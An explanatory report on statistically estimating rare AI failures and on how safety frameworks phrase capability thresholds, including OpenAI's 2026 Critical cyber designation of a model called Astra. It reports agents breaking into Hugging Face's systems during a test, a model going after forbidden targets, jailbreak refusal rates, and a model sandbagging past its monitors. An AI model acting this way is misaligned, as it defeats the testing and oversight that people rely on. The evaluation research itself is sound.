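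### When deployment differs from the test

All the forecasts depend on the test and deployment queries coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, or when attackers adapt their queries to the model. Their largest deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, while a real deployment might be a million to ten million times larger.

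*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of how the forecast can fail even with a single source. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. When such prompts differ in kind from the rest, the highest scores in the test set carry no information about them. The forecast can also fail because the true tail curves away from the straight line.

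They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. This result should count heavily against using the forecasts by themselves to approve a release, although an offensive first word is a mild and rather specific kind of failure.

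Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for errors in the forecast. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. The method is promising for known kinds of rare input, but it seems to offer little protection against kinds missing from the large set, because the training includes no examples of them.

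Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the reliance on one fixed sentence. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request, so a developer who tested one answer per request could have chosen the wrong model.

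Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues therefore alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They then reweight the answers to estimate how often the original model gives harmful ones, as in the example of the hairpin bends. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and an AI judge that reliably recognises harmful answers.

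Because the estimates took less compute, the researchers could also measure the effect of rewording. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get round the refusals. The rephrasing often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a low probability for one wording is poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

Their forecasts for unseen requests were accurate, but their test was easier than those of Jones and colleagues. They used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the other 70%, so the deployment set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set. Rewordings of the same request could also appear in both sets.

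### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much smaller probabilities in a far more artificial setting. They took language models with one, two or four layers, gave them random text from eight exactly defined sources, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. The tokens they chose had true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they established using about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls. With that few calls, plain sampling would nearly always find no instances.

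One group of methods used importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produce the rare output. A second group measured the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the level that would produce the rare output. Both groups beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but we can still estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambling as random. A model that misbehaved only when it saw a secret password would pose a similar problem.

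Jones and colleagues' method is closer to actual use because it works on ordinary text and commercial models, but it assumes that the tail has a particular shape. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling doesn't need that assumption, but it requires access to the model's internal calculations and an exactly specified distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton also studied single tokens, while the behaviours that worry people usually involve long series of actions. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches for rare events among a trained model's internal activations, because text is hard to adjust in small steps.

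To judge the risk of severe harm, a developer needs to know how the probability falls as the harm gets worse. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate this without access to the model's internals. They draw prompts from a fixed random process, keep the fraction with the most severe results, generate more prompts within that group, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times, the remaining group represents 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the original prompts. If 30% of that group exceeds the chosen severity level, the estimated probability is 0.0003. The estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

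The behaviours they measured, extremely long answers and endless repetition, waste computing power but seldom endanger anyone. A mathematical rule assembled the prompts from tokens, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use. Tests on realistic conversations come closer to estimating this, but Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's version of such a test becomes less precise when events are rare enough.

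### Testing every environment separately

An evaluator could drop the average and estimate the failure rate in each environment. The result is a risk profile, a list with one failure rate per environment, and the uneven agent's 0.5 would stand out in it immediately. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out the cost. Estimating a single average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs. If the m environments have nothing in common, estimating all their failure rates takes on the order of

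m / ε²

runs. With ε = 0.05, that is about 400 runs for the average and 400,000 for a profile of 1,000 environments, ignoring constant factors. Estimating only the highest failure rate is no cheaper in general, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment has it.

This bound describes the hardest case, in which all the failure rates are close to 0.5 and so are difficult to tell apart. Finding the uneven agent's bad environment takes much less work. Ten runs in each environment, 10,000 in all, would produce at least one failure in the bad one 99.9% of the time. About ten of the good environments would also produce a failure by chance, and the evaluator could retest that short list. This is harder in practice because a long task can be very expensive to run and the list of environments is never complete.

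Overlap between environments reduces the cost. Suppose each of 1,000 environments consists of a different half of the same pool of tasks. A run on any task then provides information about roughly half the environments. Wu and colleagues measure overlap by how well one shared set of tests can represent every environment, and call the result V. The number of runs needed is on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

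where δ is the accepted chance of error. In the example V is at most 1, so the factor 1 + V is at most 2, whereas testing each environment separately would put 1,000 in its place. The saving disappears for an environment that contains something the shared tests almost never include, which is unfortunately a fair description of many rare disasters.

Even a huge number of tests cannot rule out a small block of failures. Suppose a model can receive about 1.1 trillion different inputs, and it either answers them all correctly or fails on 1,001 consecutive inputs somewhere among them. An evaluator who tries 270 million inputs will miss the block at least three quarters of the time. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result that holds even for quite simple models and for evaluators who use earlier results to choose each test.

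Knowing how a model works can make rare failures easier to rule out. For some simple mathematical functions, any error in a model's rule produces wrong answers on half of all inputs, so a few random tests are enough to detect it. Nobody has shown that the failures of large language models are spread across inputs in a way that makes them this easy to detect.

### Scoring reliability apart from accuracy

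Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, keep the average but refuse to rely on it alone. They measure an agent's consistency, its robustness to changes in wording and tools, its ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of its rule violations. If p_t is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at task t, its consistency of outcome is the average over all tasks of

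(2p_t − 1)²

The formula gives a score of 1 both to an agent that always succeeds at a task and to one that always fails. A success rate of 0.5 scores 0, and a rate of 0.9 scores 0.64. The formula therefore distinguishes an agent that always fails on the same tenth of tasks from one that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its runs at every task. Both are 90% accurate, but the first is much easier to use safely because its failures are predictable.

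For safety, their score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with severity set at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. They leave this score out of the overall reliability average, because good results elsewhere could otherwise cover up rare violations. They treat any decline in safety as a separate matter that an agent must not trade against better performance.

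But even by itself, the safety score can hide a rare disaster. An agent that causes a serious violation in 1% of runs scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of runs (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99). The formula weights a serious violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, so an unauthorised transfer of a customer's savings could count the same as four minor violations.

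Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, running every task five times. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and barely visible ones on more open-ended research tasks. Many agents that could solve a task did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. The newest models broke rules less often, and their serious violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

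The evidence on serious violations is limited. The safety analysis of customer service ran each model five times on 26 tasks, for a total of 130 runs per model. A model with no serious violations in 130 independent runs could still have a true violation rate above 2%. Also, an AI judge decided what counted as a violation, and each benchmark used only one agent program.

### What testing alone cannot show

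Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot show that software meets the extremely low failure rates required in aircraft and similar systems. The arithmetic is the same as for a model with no successes in its test runs. To show with 95% confidence that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight-hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. That would take 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of continuous flight. Any important change to the software would make the earlier hours weaker evidence about the new version.

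Three billion answers are easier to collect than three billion flight-hours. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day, so a popular service could collect that many answers within days. But the developer would have to release the model first, and someone would still have to recognise a catastrophic answer among the three billion. For long agent tasks that use millions of tokens each, collecting three billion runs is infeasible.

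Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy. Aircraft have well-defined ways of failing and long accident records, whereas a general-purpose AI system faces an open-ended range of inputs and may behave differently when it detects a test. No finite set of tests can establish its probability of failure. Navaie does take from aviation the principle that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse or harder to reverse.

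Engineers who need very low failure rates combine tests with other evidence, such as analysis of the design, and use several layers of protection. Suppose an evaluator tests two safeguards about 30,000 times each and sees no failures, which is enough to conclude with reasonable confidence that each fails at most once in 10,000 attempts. If they fail independently, both will fail together at most once in 100 million attempts. But if a single flaw disables both once in 100,000 attempts, they will fail together about a thousand times more often than that, and the separate tests would probably not reveal the flaw. Two AI monitors built from the same model could easily share such a flaw. A claim of very low risk therefore depends on an argument that the safeguards fail independently, which requires knowing how they work.

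### The case for averages

Much of this criticism can be answered by choosing a better average. The failure rate of 0.0015 hid the chemical plant, but the expected loss of $5,001 per run, which is also an average, did not, because nearly all of it came from the plant. With the correct weights and severities, expected loss counts every rare disaster in full, so the fault lies with an evaluator who never sampled the bad environment or who scored every failure as equally bad. The weakness in Rabanser and colleagues' safety score also comes from how it weights severity. If a serious violation counted 10,000 times as much as a minor one, the two agents that scored the same would have very different scores.

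A defender can handle correlation similarly, by treating a day's work by all 1,000 copies as one run and scoring the total harm. A day on which every copy fails then gets a severity score that reflects the lack of any backup. Averaging over single copies would miss that lack of backup, however severely each failure is scored.

This defence of expected loss is weaker where people cannot agree on how severe a harm is. A company with $1 million in reserves might budget for a steady loss of $5,000 per run, but a single loss of $10 million would bankrupt it. The expected loss can reflect this if the evaluator adds the cost of bankruptcy. For the loss of many lives, or for irreversible harm, the severity figure is a moral judgment, and reasonable people may differ by a factor of a thousand. If there is a separate limit on the worst cases, they can agree on which outcomes to forbid without agreeing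 on how severe they are.

Assigning the correct severity to each failure also doesn't help if most of the expected loss comes from events too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a system causes a $1,000 loss once in 1,000 runs, a $10,000 loss once in 10,000 runs, and so on up to a $1 billion loss once in a billion runs. Each of the seven sizes of loss adds $1 to the expected loss, so the total is $7 per run. An evaluator with 10,000 runs would typically see the two smallest sizes and estimate about $2. If damage instead grew twentyfold with each tenfold drop in probability, the total would be $127 per run, and the two sizes the evaluator could expect to see would account for $3 of it.

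## How safety frameworks write their thresholds

Tests cannot measure the expected loss from very rare disasters, so a developer that waited for a reliable figure might never act. In their safety frameworks, developers instead describe dangerous abilities in words and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. The descriptions include a goal and often some features of the environments, but seldom how many attempts the model may have or how often it must succeed.

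### What the texts specify and what they leave blank

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with a High ability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a Critical ability also needs them during development.

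The table compares some of these thresholds with one from Meta's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes.

| Threshold | Goal | Environments | Human help | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber, first condition | Find unknown flaws and develop working exploits "of all severity levels" | "Many" hardened, real-world critical systems | None | Blank | Blank |
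| OpenAI, Critical cyber, second condition | Devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish | Hardened targets | A high-level goal only | Blank | Blank |
| OpenAI, High biological and chemical | Help novices create known threats | Blank | A person works with the model's help | Blank | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement, one of two tests | Produce a new generation of model | Blank | None (full automation) | Blank | Five times the speed of 2024, for several months |
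| Meta, automated network attack | Achieve an end such as ransom or the theft of secrets | A company-sized network with best-practice protection | None | Blank, but at well below the black-market price | Blank |

No threshold in the table includes a required success rate. The number in the self-improvement test measures speed. Meta's price limit comes closest to a limit on attempts, because an attacker who pays for each attempt can keep trying until the total approaches the cost of hiring criminals. If criminals charge $50,000 and one attempt costs $500, the attacker can make somewhat fewer than 100 attempts.

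Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the edition that the study graded, these levels correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the text doesn't define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Google DeepMind describes its levels for misaligned models as exploratory and gives no criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set risk-management criteria. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers and includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Its tiers cover harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves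 out because OpenAI thinks the risks of persuasion do not fit that framework's definition of severe harm. A company's list of dangerous abilities can therefore differ between its documents, although OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its handling of the most serious risks.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, but when the framework's thresholds are vague, it is unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could more easily show that a company ignored a threshold set at a success rate of 0.5 than that it misjudged what "meaningful" meant.

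### The words that stand in for numbers

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold is more specific than most. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw. A model reaches the threshold if it can find zero-days and develop exploits for them, "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

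In the notation used so far, the first condition has roughly this form:

number of hardened critical systems e with p_e(π) ≥ q is at least m

"Can" replaces q, the success probability required to count as capable, and "many" replaces m. "Hardened" and "critical" determine which systems belong on the list, and "without human intervention" limits the help the model may receive. It is unclear whether the model must produce exploits of every severity level in each system or only across all the systems combined.

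This is a count of systems, which can behave quite differently from an average. If there are 100 hardened critical systems, model A might have a 2% chance of success against each, while model B always succeeds against two and never against the rest. Both have an average success of 0.02. If the required probability q is 0.5 and each model has one attempt per system, A reaches it on no systems and B on two. With 50 independent attempts per system, A's chance rises to 64% on every system, so all 100 count, while B's count stays at two. If "many" means ten, A is Critical with 50 attempts per system but not with one, and the threshold doesn't specify how many attempts to allow.

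"Hardened" has no stated standard either. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical threshold to "hardened" targets, so the difference between the two levels depends partly on the word "reasonably". When the 2025 version came out, ailabwatch called the High cyber threshold vague and thought the Critical one sounded extremely high.

OpenAI uses numbers to help decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed one. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts. The group's judgement is "holistic", meaning that it also considers evidence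 such as how well designed the tests were. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

### The GPT-6 Astra decision

The first model to reach the Critical level went through this procedure in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that view the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

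Saying that OpenAI "cannot rule out" a capability is a much weaker claim than saying that Astra has it. It means that OpenAI could no longer make a convincing case that Astra lacked the capability. OpenAI still tightened access to the model and the protection of its weights, began to monitor all of its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

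The Preparedness Framework appears to require more than this once a model is Critical, namely that OpenAI halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and let the rest continue under stronger controls. That is consistent with the rule if the new controls count as the required specification, and on 7 August the company had not yet found that the model was Critical. But the 2025 text contains no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check the controls.

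A separate incident in July had already made OpenAI more cautious. During a hacking test, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

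In the monitoring system described in the same announcement, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

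On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two kinds of evidence, the first of which is benchmark scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for publicly known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in one browser component. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's results, reports scores on the newer set of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

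The second kind of evidence comes from expert-led assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, Astra found flaws that nobody had reported and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from its investigation as a whole that the model met the threshold.

The safeguards that followed address both criminal use of the model and actions the model takes without permission. In a set of attempts to get round cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also placed tempting but forbidden targets in a simulated version of the test from the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra in none. The company added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity and at first restricted advanced security work to a small group of testers. According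 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also hinder some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, again without giving a number. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, at least one of ten independent requests would get through about 59% of the time, but the requests in that set were designed to get past the model, and other layers of protection back up its refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for repeated attempts in another test. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help every time, which is pass^n in the notation used earlier. OpenAI thus measures one of its safeguards against a stated number of attempts, although its capability threshold does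 not mention attempts.

### A success rate or a demonstration

In its announcement of the designation, OpenAI reports success rates but does not say what score on ExploitBench, or on the newer set, would have counted as Critical. Both sets also start from known flaws, whereas the first condition requires the model to find unknown ones. Astra found two unknown flaws while attempting the newer set, but that count is not a success rate. The expert-led assessments match the wording of the threshold more closely, but they showed what Astra can do, not how often it succeeds. OpenAI therefore seems to have based its decision mainly on demonstrations, with the benchmarks as support.

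A demonstration is reasonable evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold, since an attacker who can retry may need only one success. It is weaker evidence when the threshold requires "many" systems. The expert-led assessments that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. That counts as two systems if "system" means a product, but if it means a computer, a flaw in one widely used browser could expose millions.

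The framework's phrase "without human intervention" raises a similar problem. OpenAI's plain-language version is that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs an expert's advice once a day would fit that description but not the framework's wording. The announcement does not specify how much the experts contributed during the assessments they led.

Outside tests also do not settle the question. Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on 226 challenges that use real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

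| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several previously unknown flaws, some of them in widely used software, and Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These tests give OpenAI's designation some support if "hardened" in its threshold means well protected by ordinary standards, but not if it means what Irregular means by "fully hardened". Differences in targets, budgets and elicitation could also explain why OpenAI's experts saw successes that Irregular did not.

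The difficulty labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for these models. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with predicted difficulty. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but Irregular does not state how many there were, so this result sets no useful upper limit on either model's chance of solving one.

The results on longer attacks are relevant to the second condition. On ten scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes, Astra's average success rate was 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 27%. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. It would therefore narrowly meet a threshold of "succeeds in most runs" and easily meet one of "has succeeded in most scenarios". On separate short tasks about avoiding detection, Astra scored 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that its advantage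 would be smaller against a network with alert defenders.

OpenAI was probably right to treat Astra as Critical on this evidence, even if the wording did not quite require it. An unnecessary designation causes some delay and inconveniences legitimate users, but a missed one could leave a very capable attacker without adequate safeguards. It will be harder for a developer to argue that a later model is below the threshold. A demonstration cannot establish that, since a failed one may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

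OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Such underperformance could lead testers to conclude wrongly that a model is unable to do a task, though it cannot undo a finding that a model has succeeded. The Preparedness Framework's remedy is to use elicitation that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the true result.

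The next Critical rating relied on counts. OpenAI gave it to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, which it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures are strong evidence for "many" if that word refers to flaws. They don't show how many attempts failed, how much computing the successes took or how much the researchers helped, so nobody can calculate a success probability from them.

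OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise its framework. In the 2025 version, it already expected to make an update before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra under almost the same two conditions it had written in April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new requirements, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI now also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

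### Thresholds about help given to people

Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons usually concern a person who uses a model. Anthropic's two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, concern the help that a model gives to people, as does OpenAI's High threshold in the same field. The system whose success matters is then the person and the model together, and the quantity of interest is the difference that the model makes:

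uplift = p_e(person with the model) − p_e(person without it)

Suppose novices complete a simulated task 2% of the time without a model and 6% of the time with it, while trained experts complete it 60% and 64% of the time. The uplift is four percentage points for both groups, but the novices' success rate triples while the experts' rises by less than a tenth. A threshold defined as "meaningful" assistance doesn't specify whether to measure uplift in percentage points or as a ratio. The size of each group also matters, because there are far more novices than experts.

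The result also depends on what the person without the model may use. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, which keeps the baseline fixed. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy based its standard for safeguards on how much a model increased people's ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". That baseline moves, so an unchanged model can provide less uplift each year because rival models improve.

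The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes three ways for developers to judge uplift in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The one that takes the least work is to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model is weaker across the relevant benchmarks than a model already judged safe without safeguards, it is probably safe too. This comparison can clear a small model but is of little use for a company's most capable model yet.

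Another approach is to test for "bottlenecks", the skills whose absence prevents most people from causing harm. If experts believe that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, evaluators can test whether the model provides it. The reasoning is the same as for multiplying milestones, since a person with only a 1% chance of completing a necessary step has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. It fails if there is a way around the step, as Højmark and colleagues found when agents reached the right answer without passing every milestone.

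The most direct way to measure uplift is to simulate a large part of the threat. Evaluators give novices a harmless version of the task, let some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' success rates. These studies are slow and need many people, which helps explain why developers rely so much on benchmarks and expert opinion. For example, an evaluator would need roughly 370 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%.

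### How the frameworks score on measurable limits

Researchers at SaferAI graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They took 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion would have scored 54%.

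The criteria on risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, produced some of the lowest scores. Meta had the highest combined score for setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Defines a risk tolerance at least in words | Meta scored 75%; eight of the twelve scored 25% or more |
| Expresses the tolerance as a probability and a severity | No company scored above 10% |
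| Seeks outside guidance on the tolerance | Almost all scored 0%; Google DeepMind scored 10% |
| Sets numerical thresholds for capability or risk | Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Sets numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Commits to halt if safeguards are inadequate | Four companies scored 50%; the other eight scored 25% or less |

A few frameworks put figures on severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company attaches a probability to these harms. A limit of "more than 100 deaths" could forbid or permit almost any powerful technology, depending on whether the acceptable chance of that many deaths is one in a billion or one in ten.

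The row on safeguards applies directly to Astra. In its framework, OpenAI promises an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the study found no company that had published a measurable one, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around refusals. Outsiders can therefore see that 91.5% is better than 59%, but they can't tell whether it is good enough.

Some frameworks also let a company weaken its response after a model crosses a threshold, depending on what competitors do, although the threshold itself stays the same. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar clause.

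The grades measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not how safe the companies are. A company could score well with precise thresholds that are far too high. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% overall, compared with SaferAI's 21%, because it also considered conduct outside the framework. The boundary between a score of 25% and one of 50% is partly a matter of opinion, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that the study graded. The low scores for giving numbers are still hard to dispute, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

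### The developers' case for words

Developers have good reasons for avoiding a fixed success rate. Threat models change, and the Frontier Model Forum describes threat modeling as continuous. A list of hardened systems written in 2025 would omit later products and might include some whose protection had become outdated. Old tests can also miss important new abilities. The Forum gives the example of a model that gains a new way to help with laboratory work, which deserves close testing even if the model's general benchmark scores are unremarkable.

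Tests also become less useful over time. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. A Critical threshold of 75% on that benchmark might have seemed sensible beforehand, but it would have required OpenAI to treat the model as Critical, although its assessors placed the model at High. A threshold of 50% on the newer set might also have seemed sensible, but Astra's 39.0% would have put it below Critical, despite the working attacks that the experts saw.

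Expert judgement can allow for such problems. OpenAI's evaluators suspected that the 100% score was contaminated, so they built a new test set and gave weight to demonstrations that no benchmark had measured. METR also relied on judgement when its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, because a mechanical rule would have required choosing one of those figures.

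The weakness of this case is that the people making the judgement usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Flexible wording lets them discount a sound test as well as a flawed one, and outsiders may be unable to tell which they have done. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had a good reason for the omission, but critics could question it only because the draft had included figures.

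Much of the case for writing thresholds in words is that a single score shouldn't automatically determine whether a model has crossed one. Developers can accept this and still publish more numbers. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds before it tests a model. If it published them along with the number of attempts and the computing budget the model is allowed, its experts could still overrule a misleading result, but they would have to explain why.

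## Whether a success probability can serve as a threshold

If OpenAI published its indicative thresholds, outsiders would want to know why it chose those scores. Koessler and colleagues would justify a capability threshold by starting from the harm society is willing to risk and working back to the model.

### Working back from tolerated risk

Setting an ability threshold from a limit on risk requires a risk model, which traces how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and indicates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Developers were already tracing these routes to harm in 2024, but Koessler and colleagues thought most considered only whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely that was. A threshold set without considering likelihood can be too strict, because criminals may never get access to the model.

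Starting from risk also puts different dangers on one scale, such as expected deaths per year. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may tolerate far more risk from one than the other without noticing.

Koessler and colleagues have serious reservations about the estimates. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the figures rest mainly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. And a company that wants a low estimate can usually find assumptions that produce one. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate stages of an attack.

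They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company with good reason to distrust its risk estimates might reasonably keep a capability threshold that those estimates call into question. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds.

### The derivation in numbers

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1% chance per year of one successful attack of a certain kind, and expects attackers to make 50 independent attempts a year with the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the condition is

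1 − (1 − p)^50 ≤ 0.01

which gives p ≤ 0.000201. The capability threshold is therefore a success probability of about one in 5,000 per attempt. By the zero-success bound, showing with 95% confidence that a model is below it takes

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.000201) ≈ 14,900

runs without a success.

The AI Security Institute's ten-run tests fall far short of this. Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success probability of up to 26%, at which an attacker with 50 attempts would be almost certain to succeed. Verifying even a 1% limit on the chance of success per attempt would take 299 runs without a success.

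The requirement depends on three inputs, and the table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Runs needed without a success |
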